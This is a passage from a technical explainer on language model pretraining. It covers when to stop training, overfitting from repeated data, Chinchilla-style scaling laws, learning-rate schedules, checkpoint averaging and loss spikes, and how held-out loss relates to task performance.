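According to this formula, doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6%. A second set of experiments also varied the size of the network and used 10% dropout, a form of regularisation that sets a random tenth of certain values inside the network to zero at each training step.

The same paper gives a lower bound on when such a run should stop. With unlimited data, the loss of a network with $N$ weights after $S$ steps is approximately

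$$L(N, S) = L(N, \infty) + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{\alpha_S}$$

Here $L(N,\infty)$ is the loss after unlimited training on unlimited data. Kaplan and colleagues assume that a run with limited data follows the same curve until overfitting begins. At the best stopping point, its loss is $L(N,D)$, the lowest it can reach with $D$ tokens. Putting $L(N,D)$ on the left and solving for $S$ gives

$$S_{\text{stop}} \gtrsim \frac{S_c}{\left[L(N,D) - L(N,\infty)\right]^{1/\alpha_S}}$$

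The formula gives a lower bound on the number of steps, because in practice the held-out loss falls more slowly when data are limited and so takes longer to reach its minimum. The more a shortage of text raises the loss, the sooner the run should stop. With the fitted values $S_c = 2{,}100$ and $\alpha_S = 0.76$, the bound is about 43,000 steps when the shortage adds 0.1 nats to the loss and about 17,000 when it adds 0.2.

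These step counts are adjusted for batch size to show how many steps training would take with very large batches. A real run takes more. At a loss of 3 and with batches of half a million tokens, the paper's formula converts 43,000 adjusted steps into about 130,000 real ones.

Converting the bound to epochs makes it easier to compare with later work. For a network of 300 million weights and a billion tokens of text, the paper's fitted formulas give a lowest loss of 2.86 with limited data and 2.54 with unlimited data. The bound is about 9,600 adjusted steps, or 34,000 real ones, which is 18 epochs. This estimate is rough because it combines several fitted formulas and depends on the paper's tokenizer and settings.

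The paper's training and held-out curves support the main assumption. For networks of 300 million weights, the held-out loss typically stayed close to that of a run with unlimited data before diverging from it. The curves also show that the gap between training loss and held-out loss is much larger than the damage from overfitting. A network that memorises its training text can lower its training loss a lot while its held-out loss is only slightly higher than it would have been with more data.

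Kaplan and colleagues mention that their formula fitted poorly for the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, where an epoch was only 40 updates. They also mention that they didn't adjust dropout for different sizes of network and dataset. Later experiments suggest that tuning regularisation matters a great deal.

### Training on the same text repeatedly

In 2023, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training on the same text repeatedly. Their models had up to 9 billion weights and trained on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. With the same amount of computation, up to four epochs of repeated text gave almost the same loss as new text. After that the benefit fell quickly, and the researchers described repetition beyond about 40 epochs as "worthless".

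They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) writes it as

$$\hat D = U_D\left(1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R_D/R^*}\right)\right)$$

$U_D$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R_D$ is the number of epochs after the first, and $R^*$ is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. The table uses $R^* = 15$ as an illustration.

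| Epochs | Equivalent epochs of new text | Value of one more epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 0.00 |

However long training continues, the text is never worth more than $1 + R^*$ epochs of new text. But the value given by the formula also never falls, so the formula predicts that an extra epoch can be useless but not harmful.

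In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. For a 300-million-parameter model with standard settings, repeating the text lowered the validation loss at first, but too many epochs raised it again.

Even when Kim and colleagues chose the best learning rate and number of epochs for each network size, a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Kaplan and colleagues had expected larger networks always to do better if training stopped at the right time. Choosing the right number of epochs evidently isn't enough when a network has several weights for every token of training text.

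### Much stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay along with the learning rate and the number of epochs. They searched until changing any one setting, up or down, no longer improved the model.

| Weights | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

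The usual weight decay is 0.1, so the two largest networks needed about 30 times as much. With a learning rate of 0.003 and a decay of 1.6, each step shrinks every weight by 0.48%. A weight with no gradient would lose half its size in about 144 steps. Weights can stay large only for patterns that keep producing gradients in the same direction, so it is harder for the network to retain a peculiarity of one document.

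With these settings, larger networks did better throughout the range. The loss followed the formula

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions of weights. This gives about 3.60 for the 300-million-weight network and 3.47 for the largest. It also predicts that even an infinitely large network couldn't get below 3.43 with this text and this method. Kim and colleagues call this limit the asymptote and use it to compare methods when computation is unlimited.

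The asymptote is much less certain than the measured losses, because it comes from a formula with three constants fitted to only four network sizes. Repeating the analysis with different random seeds moved the estimated asymptotes by at most 0.02, but that doesn't test whether the formula still holds for networks ten or a hundred times larger.

Strong weight decay also didn't make it safe to repeat the data indefinitely. The best settings still used only 8 or 16 epochs, and the larger networks used fewer. The formula describes a loss that keeps falling with network size, not with the number of epochs.

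### Averaging several models

Ensembling lowered the loss further. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, here with different starting weights and document orders. Its prediction comes from averaging the models' logits and then applying softmax.

This is the same as multiplying the $K$ models' probabilities for each token, taking the $K$th root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, with a single alternative token, the ensemble gives it 0.75. The ensemble's loss is 0.288, while the average of the two separate losses is 0.399. In general,

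$$L_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k L_k + \ln Z, \qquad Z = \sum_x \prod_k p_k(x)^{1/K}$$

where $Z$ is the total before rescaling. It is never more than 1, so $\ln Z$ is never positive, and the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. The more the members disagree, the smaller $Z$ is and the larger the benefit. An ensemble can still do worse than its best member.

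Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-weight models would approach 3.34 as more models were added, while the loss of a single model would approach 3.43 as its size grew. An ensemble of three models already had a loss below 3.43, so its advantage over a single model of any size doesn't depend on extrapolating the ensemble's loss. When Kim and colleagues chose the settings that were best for a large ensemble instead of for one model, the ensemble's estimated limit fell to 3.27. Those settings had more epochs and less weight decay, so each member overfitted more.

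Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models for multiple epochs on 10 million to 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. For a given model size, the validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Larger models reached the minimum in fewer epochs. Ensembles reached it later, and their loss rose less afterwards. With 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model of twice the width, for about the same computation.

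Their theory uses a much simpler kind of model, with squared error in place of cross-entropy. It divides the error into a part that all the models share and a part that varies between them. Averaging $K$ models leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by $K$. Late in training, the part that varies between models grows without limit while the shared part does not. In one version of the theory, the loss after a training time $\tau$ is approximately

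$$L(\tau) \approx C + \frac{D}{\tau} + \frac{H\sqrt{\tau}}{K}$$

where $C$, $D$ and $H$ are constants. The second term falls as the models learn, and the third rises as they overfit. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping time:

$$\tau^{3/2} = \frac{2DK}{H}$$

The best training time therefore grows in proportion to $K^{2/3}$, so eight models should each train four times as long as one. In other versions of the theory, it grows in proportion to $K$ or levels off, depending on how the useful information is distributed among the model's inputs. The theory explains why a checkpoint trained past its own lowest validation loss can still be a good member of an ensemble, though it doesn't predict the best number of epochs for a real transformer. Developers who plan to average models should therefore choose the stopping point by the ensemble's validation loss.

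An ensemble of eight models needs eight times as much computation as one model for every prediction. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by training one network of 300 million weights to imitate an ensemble of eight. The single network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size.

### Changing the exercises at each pass

Developers can also delay overfitting by altering the text each time the model reads it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tested this on a model with 150 million weights, trained on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the text usually recommended for a model of that size. With ordinary next-token training, the validation loss fell to a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16. It then rose for the rest of the 100-epoch run, ending well above its level after the first epoch.

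The most effective single change replaced 15% of the context tokens with random ones but kept the prediction targets unchanged. This lowered the minimum held-out loss to 3.841, at epoch 28. Another version usually trained the model to predict the next token but sometimes one up to five places ahead, and its minimum was 3.870, at epoch 60. When all five distances were equally likely, the minimum was 4.016, no better than with ordinary training, so the training task had to stay close to the one on which the researchers measured the loss.

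The best combination used a small amount of random replacement, some prediction of tokens further ahead, and some text in reverse order. Its loss was 3.805, or a perplexity of 45, compared with 55 for ordinary training. But all these runs had a weight decay of only 0.033, far below the values Kim and colleagues found best for networks of this size. Much of the improvement might disappear if the ordinary model had properly tuned weight decay, and the paper's main comparison can't show how much.

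Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, changed part of the training objective instead. Some of the time, their models predicted randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Because different tokens are hidden each time, the model rarely trains on the same exercise twice. Over 128 epochs, a model trained only on next-token prediction overfitted badly, while a model trained on both tasks also improved quickly at first but did not decline later.

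### Does repetition eventually do harm?

The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues predicts that held-out loss never rises as data is repeated, but later experiments found that it does. Much of this disagreement comes from how they built the formula. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues saw some runs overfit and left most of them out when fitting it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* calls the assumption that loss never rises a flaw. The augmentation study is milder, saying that the formula describes the period when repetition still helps and that its own runs went beyond that period. This seems the fairest reading. The formula is useful for choosing between two and four epochs, but not for judging whether 100 are safe.

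The experiments also disagree about when the harm begins.

| Source | Weights | Distinct tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Several sizes | 10–100 million | Minimum after about 9–14 epochs at a fixed size |
| *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* | 150 million | 75 million | Minimum at epoch 16 |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million–1.4 billion | 200 million | Best at 8–16 epochs with tuned weight decay |
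| Samuel and Charpentier | 470 million | 2 billion | No overfitting in about 16 epochs |
| Samuel and Charpentier | 470 million | 1 billion | Overfitting in about 32 epochs |

Samuel and Charpentier kept each run's total at 32 billion tokens, so their runs with more epochs also had less distinct text. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of repetition from that of a smaller dataset. A run that hadn't overfitted after 16 epochs might have done so if it had continued.

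The relation between the size of the network and the amount of text probably explains part of the variation. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* fitted a rule to 21,345 runs of models that learn to fill in hidden tokens. The number of epochs before the loss rises was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{U_D^{0.39}}{N^{0.55}}$$

Doubling the distinct text allows about 31% more epochs, and doubling the number of weights allows about 32% fewer. Yang and colleagues also found that larger next-token models overfit sooner, but in their experiments the amount of text had less effect on the best number of epochs. The number of epochs differs greatly between the two kinds of model, so the fitted rule can't be used to set it for next-token training. For a model with 10 billion weights and a trillion distinct tokens, the rule gives about 1,100 epochs.

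Repetition therefore eventually harms ordinary next-token models in these settings, often between 10 and 30 epochs. These experiments used small networks and at most a few billion distinct tokens, so they don't show when a model with hundreds of billions of weights would begin to overfit on trillions of tokens. Repeating that much text even ten times would be extremely expensive.

### How the stopping rule affects the model

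Two checkpoints with the same held-out loss can be quite different models. In the two-weight example, the held-out loss is about 0.03 at step 13, when the weights are 0.75 and 0.13, and again at step 300, when they are 1.00 and 2.59. At step 13 the model hasn't finished learning the real pattern, and by step 300 it has begun to learn an accidental one. Restoring the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss avoids both problems, but stopping after a fixed number of steps could produce either.

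Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, examined a case where the number of epochs made a large difference. McCoy and Griffiths had trained a network to learn formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They first gave it practice on 25,000 small languages, adjusting its starting weights so that it could learn a new one quickly. Afterward, the network learned from 10 or 100 example strings about as well as a Bayesian program that prefers simple rules. McCoy and Griffiths concluded that the practice had given the network a similar preference, or prior.

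Well and colleagues found that the original code trained the network on each new language for 6 to 15 epochs. They kept the same starting weights and cross-entropy loss but extended training to 55 epochs. As the training loss fell, the loss on a test set of a million strings gradually rose, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training. One such language had 13,717 different test strings, of which 6 were among the 10 training examples. The test loss stayed low where most test strings were copies of training strings, because memorising the training strings was enough.

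A defender of the original claim could reply that stopping early is a kind of prior. A network that takes only a few steps can't move far from its starting weights, so training tends to end at solutions near them. In the two-weight example, stopping at step 30 keeps the second weight close to 0. Well and colleagues object that the mathematical result behind this reply covers linear regression under special assumptions, and that solutions near the starting weights need not be the ones to which the Bayesian program gives higher probability. The number of epochs was also fixed in advance, so training didn't trade off closeness to the starting weights against the loss.

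They also tested whether the briefly trained network had learned the rule of a language, using strings of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. With 1,000 training strings, the longest of which had 16 of each letter, the network got a perfect score on the 25 most common strings. But it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 of each letter, and predicted it too soon for longer strings. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct up to 45 of each letter. This type of network can represent an exact counter, but neither the starting weights nor the short training led it to the rule that the Bayesian program found.

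## Stopping at a planned budget while the loss still falls

Developers train the largest models on most of the training text only once, and the held-out loss is normally still falling when training ends. They stop because they have used up the computing power they set aside for the run.

Held-out loss is unlikely to rise in a run like this. If every batch is a random sample of text the model hasn't trained on, the batch's gradient is, on average, the gradient of the expected loss on new text. Each update therefore tends to lower that loss.

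### Training loss as a test on new text

The software calculates a batch's loss before it uses the batch to update the weights. If the batch is new, the loss therefore measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. For this reason, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss.

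The loss needs smoothing because one batch is a small sample. If a batch has 60 sequences whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, the batch's average loss has a standard error of about 0.08. Averaging over 1,000 batches reduces that to about 0.002, but the average then includes losses from older, slightly worse weights.

The estimate fails if the text isn't new. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training curve with 16 regular dips in each phase. Duplicate documents were at about the same place in each of the 16 parts of the data, and the loss fell whenever the run reached them. Developers also repeat some sources on purpose in large runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, with 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but less than one through most of the other sources. A held-out set is still useful for checking such a run, and it stays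 the same when developers change the mix of training text.

### How computing power becomes a number of tokens

Kaplan and colleagues estimate the computation for a training run as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens, and $C$ counts single additions and multiplications. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this with a more detailed count for six networks and found differences of at most 10%.

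Suppose a developer has a budget of $10^{21}$ operations and wants to train on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb. If $N$ is the number of weights, then $6 \times N \times 20N = 10^{21}$, which gives about 2.9 billion weights and 58 billion tokens.

Kumaresan and colleagues built a Tamil model close to this example. They trained its 2.5 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, using about $7.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Training took 148 hours and cost about $4,765, within a limit of $5,000.

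Some networks use only part of their weights for each token, and $N$ then counts only that part. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* uses about 23.6 billion of its 379 billion weights for each token. Training it on the first 15.1 trillion tokens therefore took about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly 2,000 times the budget in the example.

### More weights or more tokens

With a fixed compute budget, a larger network has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should choose a very large network and stop training well before its loss levels off. Their formula for the loss, given earlier, adds a term that falls with the number of weights to one that falls with the number of steps. For a fixed amount of computation, the sum is lowest when the second term is $\alpha_N/\alpha_S = 0.077/0.76$, or about 10%, of the first. It is therefore best to stop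 when the loss is about 10% above the value the network would eventually reach.

Developers at the time typically trained a network until its loss was much closer to its final value than Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their method would reach the same loss as stopping 2% above that final value, but with 65% less computation, using a network 2.7 times as large and 7.7 times fewer updates.

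Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion weights, agreed that efficient training stops before the loss levels off but found that it should continue much longer than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. With ten times as much computation, Kaplan and colleagues would make the network 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2 times.

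Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every network, regardless of the run length they were studying. The losses they recorded partway through were therefore higher than those of a run planned to end at that point, which would already have lowered its learning rate. The two teams also counted the weights differently, which accounts for another part of the disagreement.

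Hoffmann and colleagues tested both rules at $10^{21}$ operations, the budget in the example. The best size was 4.68 billion weights under the old rule and 2.86 billion under the new one. They trained networks close to those sizes, and the smaller one had the lower final loss. They then trained Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but gave it 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on every part of the Pile that they tested. On web pages, it scored 0.667 bits per byte, compared with 0.691 for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test text, but Chinchilla also did better on most other tasks.

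### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the final loss:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

$E$ stands for the entropy of the text, the second term for the limits of a network with $N$ weights, and the third for the effect of training on only $D$ tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure and refitted the formula. The table gives both sets of constants and the losses they predict for a network with 2.9 billion weights.

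| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Loss at 58 billion tokens | Loss at 115 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 2.297 | 2.234 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 2.306 | 2.252 |

With the newer constants, the loss in the example is

$$1.8172 + 0.2470 + 0.2414 = 2.3056$$

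Doubling the tokens doubles the computation but reduces only the last term, to 0.1873, so the loss falls by about 0.054 nats. These predictions apply to DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so they are not a standard for models trained on other data.

The two fits predict similar losses here but lead to different budgets. The original fit implies about 70 tokens per weight, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes in the original. The paper rounds $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the last term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too soon, because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 runs.

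In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found a discrepancy of up to 15.2% between the published network sizes and a standard calculation, but the best ratio remains about 20 tokens per parameter whichever sizes they use. That makes the ratio more trustworthy than the formula's estimate of entropy, which differs by 0.12 nats between the two fits.

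Developers use such formulas to forecast the loss of a run that is too expensive to repeat. The forecast is less reliable far outside the range of the test runs. On one set of runs, a newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) reduced the forecast error by about two thirds for larger networks and by more than half for longer training, but it was hardly better at the furthest extrapolation.

Forecasts are also useful during training. Four *K2-Horizon* models of very different sizes had nearly identical loss curves after rescaling. If a large run's curve departs from that of smaller runs, the developers have a reason to look for a fault.

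### Training past the cheapest point

The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training, but it ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Each token a model reads or writes in use takes about two operations per weight. The refitted formula predicts the same loss, 2.306, for all three of these models:

| Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Training operations | Operations per token in use |
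|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 20 | $1.00 \times 10^{21}$ | 5.8 billion |
| 2 billion | 87 billion | 44 | $1.04 \times 10^{21}$ | 4 billion |
| 1 billion | 306 billion | 306 | $1.83 \times 10^{21}$ | 2 billion |

The 2-billion-weight model takes 4% more computation to train than the largest one, but 31% less each time someone uses it. The savings make up for the extra training computation after about 25 billion tokens of use. For the smallest model, this takes about 220 billion tokens, which is still not much for a popular service.

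In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers who expect around a billion requests train smaller models for longer. They trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per weight. But they found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to weights overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios, so the smallest model in the table would probably need more than 306 billion tokens.

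According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher trained on only one or two tokens per weight. Developers have since gone far past 20 tokens per weight. The *K2-Horizon* model with 9 billion weights trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,400 per weight. Apart from any effect on later fine-tuning, the main drawback of training this long is the extra computation.

This approach depends on having enough text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows only 3%. If that continues, more runs will have to repeat their text, and developers will again have to watch for a rising held-out loss.

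### Why developers plan the end in advance

Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so they need to know roughly when it will end. Lowering it reduces the effect of batch noise. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, and each gradient has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the average loss stays above the minimum by about

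$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

Halving the learning rate halves this excess loss. Training at a low rate throughout would waste computation, so the reduction, called decay, comes late in the run. A checkpoint saved before the decay has a higher loss than one saved after it, even if it has learned nearly as much.

For years the standard choice was a cosine schedule. After a short warm-up, the learning rate at step $t$ of $T$ is

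$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \frac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

This formula includes $T$, so the developer has to choose the length of the run at the start. Hoffmann and colleagues, who lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, found clearly worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. The final rate is still 19% of the peak when the schedule is 25% too long, and 55% when it is twice as long as the run. A small mismatch does little harm. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model with 32 billion weights had a schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, so its schedule was only 8% too long.

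A warmup–stable–decay schedule lets the developer decide the length of a run after it has started. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, then falls over the last part. The developer can start the decay from any checkpoint in the constant phase, or extend that phase if more text or computing time becomes available. Comparing several run lengths also takes fewer tokens. Testing runs of 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens takes 350 billion tokens with separate cosine schedules, but 230 billion with one constant phase and three branches, if each decay takes the last 20% of its run.

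*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a constant rate followed by a 20% decay almost exactly matched the best cosine schedule. In a longer run, a decay over only the last 5% came close. *IMU-1* (2026) reports these training losses for a small model:

| Schedule | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.125 |
| Constant rate, no decay | 3.188 |
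| Decay over the last 10% | 3.234 |
| Decay over the last 20% | 3.125 |
| Decay over the last 30% | 3.172 |

The figures in *IMU-1* are too rough to support its conclusions that the length of the decay is critical and that a 20% decay exactly matches a cosine schedule. All five are multiples of 1/64 before rounding, which suggests that the software stored them in a low-precision format that would hide smaller differences. A 10% decay also did worse than no decay, which looks more like noise than a real effect.

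*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) offers theoretical support for the late drop in loss. In much simpler problems, whose loss has a single valley, a mathematical upper limit on the loss also falls suddenly when the learning rate starts to decay.

Many large projects now use this schedule, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), and the constant phase can last for months. Projects that use it can still plan the whole run in advance. For example, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a run of 20 trillion tokens that reduced the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak over the last 5 trillion.

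The drop in loss during the decay isn't always due to the learning rate alone. Kumaresan and colleagues used 43.5 billion tokens for the constant phase and 6.5 billion for the decay. At the start of the decay they also changed the mix of text and lengthened the context, so their training curve doesn't show how much each of the three changes affected the loss. Measuring the loss on a fixed held-out set would at least have ruled out that it fell only because the new text was easier to predict.

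### Averaging checkpoints instead

Developers can get much of the benefit of learning-rate decay by averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints. If the checkpoints lie in different directions around the same minimum, their average is closer to that minimum than a typical checkpoint is. *WSM* (2025) shows a mathematical connection between checkpoint averaging and learning-rate decay.

Suppose a developer averages four checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate. All four include every update before the first checkpoint, so those updates count in full. Three of the four include the updates between the first and second, so those count for three quarters. The next group counts for half and the last for a quarter. This is similar to lowering the learning rate in three steps, but not identical, because the run calculated its later gradients at the original weights, not the averaged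 ones.

Five of the six *K2-Horizon* models kept a constant learning rate to the end of pretraining, and the team then averaged their final checkpoints. The team still lowered the rate during mid-training, so averaging delayed the decay but did not fully replace it.

Averaging checkpoints also gives a better estimate, partway through a run, of how good the finished model will be. The alternative is to branch off and run a decay each time, which *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) estimates would have taken about 16% of its pretraining computation. Averaging seemed to work best as a substitute for short decays. The final base model was an average of checkpoints covering 500 billion tokens, even though the run had a full decay.

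For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the developers made many such averages, each covering between 125 billion and 1 trillion tokens. The run ended at its token budget, but they used test results to choose an average with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code.

### Loss spikes and restarts

The training loss sometimes jumps before a long run reaches its planned end, which developers call a loss spike. The loss often recovers by itself, but some spikes ruin the run unless developers intervene.

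Unusual text can cause a spike. *Mellum2 Technical Report* traces two early spikes to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token repeated through the whole context. The developers removed sequences with fewer than 82 different tokens out of 8,192.

The training text alone often isn't enough to cause a loss spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers replayed the same batches from different checkpoints and the spikes didn't return. In its own experiments, sudden spikes depended heavily on individual tokens and their contexts, but skipping the batches that caused them delayed the next failure by only a few steps. Another kind of spike appeared only after long training and ended the run, so a short trial can't rule it out.

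A spike in training loss may have damaged the model even if the loss comes back down. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes further training of language models on 304 billion tokens of text and biological data, measured the held-out loss before and after each large spike to check for this. The losses were nearly the same, and training continued without returning to an earlier checkpoint. This is a good use of held-out text in a run that makes only one pass through its data.

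Developers also try to prevent spikes. *IronLLM* (2026) skips an update when unusual data makes the gradient extremely large. Changing the network's structure may also help. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that spikes in gradient size became more common as Olmo 3 trained but stayed at a low level in a model with a different structure. It calls this preliminary evidence that the new structure is more stable.

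Hardware failures can also interrupt a run. Kumaresan and colleagues lost the final checkpoint of an earlier model when its machine shut down. For the next model, they copied the newest checkpoint to another machine about every two hours, and the run finished without a restart.

A published curve can hide interruptions. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) presents a single curve for about 2.07 trillion tokens, assembled from 26 segments. Where two segments cover the same steps, the curve shows only the newer one. The developers also released the original records, so readers can check what the curve leaves out.

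### What developers publish

*Olmo 3* includes the training loss and gradient curves of its base models. *K2-Horizon* provides training logs and checkpoints from every stage for all six of its models. It notes that developers who release a model's weights rarely release its data, its intermediate checkpoints or the decisions behind it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the token budgets, learning-rate schedules, pretraining loss curves or full records of loss spikes and restarts for their leading closed models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those training runs stopped at a planned budget, ended early, or went back to an earlier checkpoint.

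## What a low held-out loss shows about a model

A model with a low held-out loss is good at predicting new text of the same kind as the held-out text. The loss doesn't directly measure whether the model answers questions correctly, states facts accurately or will improve much in post-training, so researchers have compared it with separate measurements of each.

### Loss and task scores

A model that predicts text better should usually do better on tasks, because a correct answer is a possible continuation of its question. But task scores may not rise in proportion to the fall in loss. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, it produces the whole answer 11% of the time. At 0.95 per token, it succeeds 60% of the time, though the loss has fallen by only 0.17 nats per token.

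Researchers can avoid such jumps by measuring the loss on the correct answer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) did this for mathematics, trivia and programming tests on which small models score close to zero. The models differed in size and in how their developers had stretched a limited supply of text. Across all the runs, this loss followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss in bits per byte, and average accuracy on five easier tests also followed a single curve. Kim and colleagues' improvements in validation loss also carried over to standard tests.

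Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion weights and compared several measures of loss with accuracy on twelve tests. For most of these measures, an S-shaped curve explained over 95% of the variation in accuracy. Even so, loss was a poor intermediate step for forecasting. When Krajewski and colleagues used smaller runs to forecast a large run's loss and then converted that loss into accuracy, the average relative error was over 6%. A formula that went straight from training computation $C$ to accuracy $Q$ had an error of about 2%:

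$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Estimating accuracy from a forecast loss adds a second error to the error in the forecast. Someone who has already trained the large model and measured its loss doesn't have this problem.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse. The 39% depends on the models and tasks in that study. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but did show one in another set with a wider range of losses.

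What a low loss shows also depends on the choice of held-out text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on the web pages in C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, the two groups had the same accuracy at the same loss on C4. But at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models were much more accurate. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predicted code badly without being any worse at HellaSwag.

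*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data determine how losses on different texts and tasks relate, while the network's size, design and tokenizer generally have limited impact. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities. That assumption seems reasonable for average scores on ordinary tests, but too strong as a general rule.

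Scores on individual tasks vary a lot between checkpoints. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports much more variation in accuracy than in validation loss, especially for small models. Averaging over several tasks, or measuring bits per byte on the answers, gave smoother curves. Where those curves had a clear minimum, they gave nearly the same best batch size as the validation loss.

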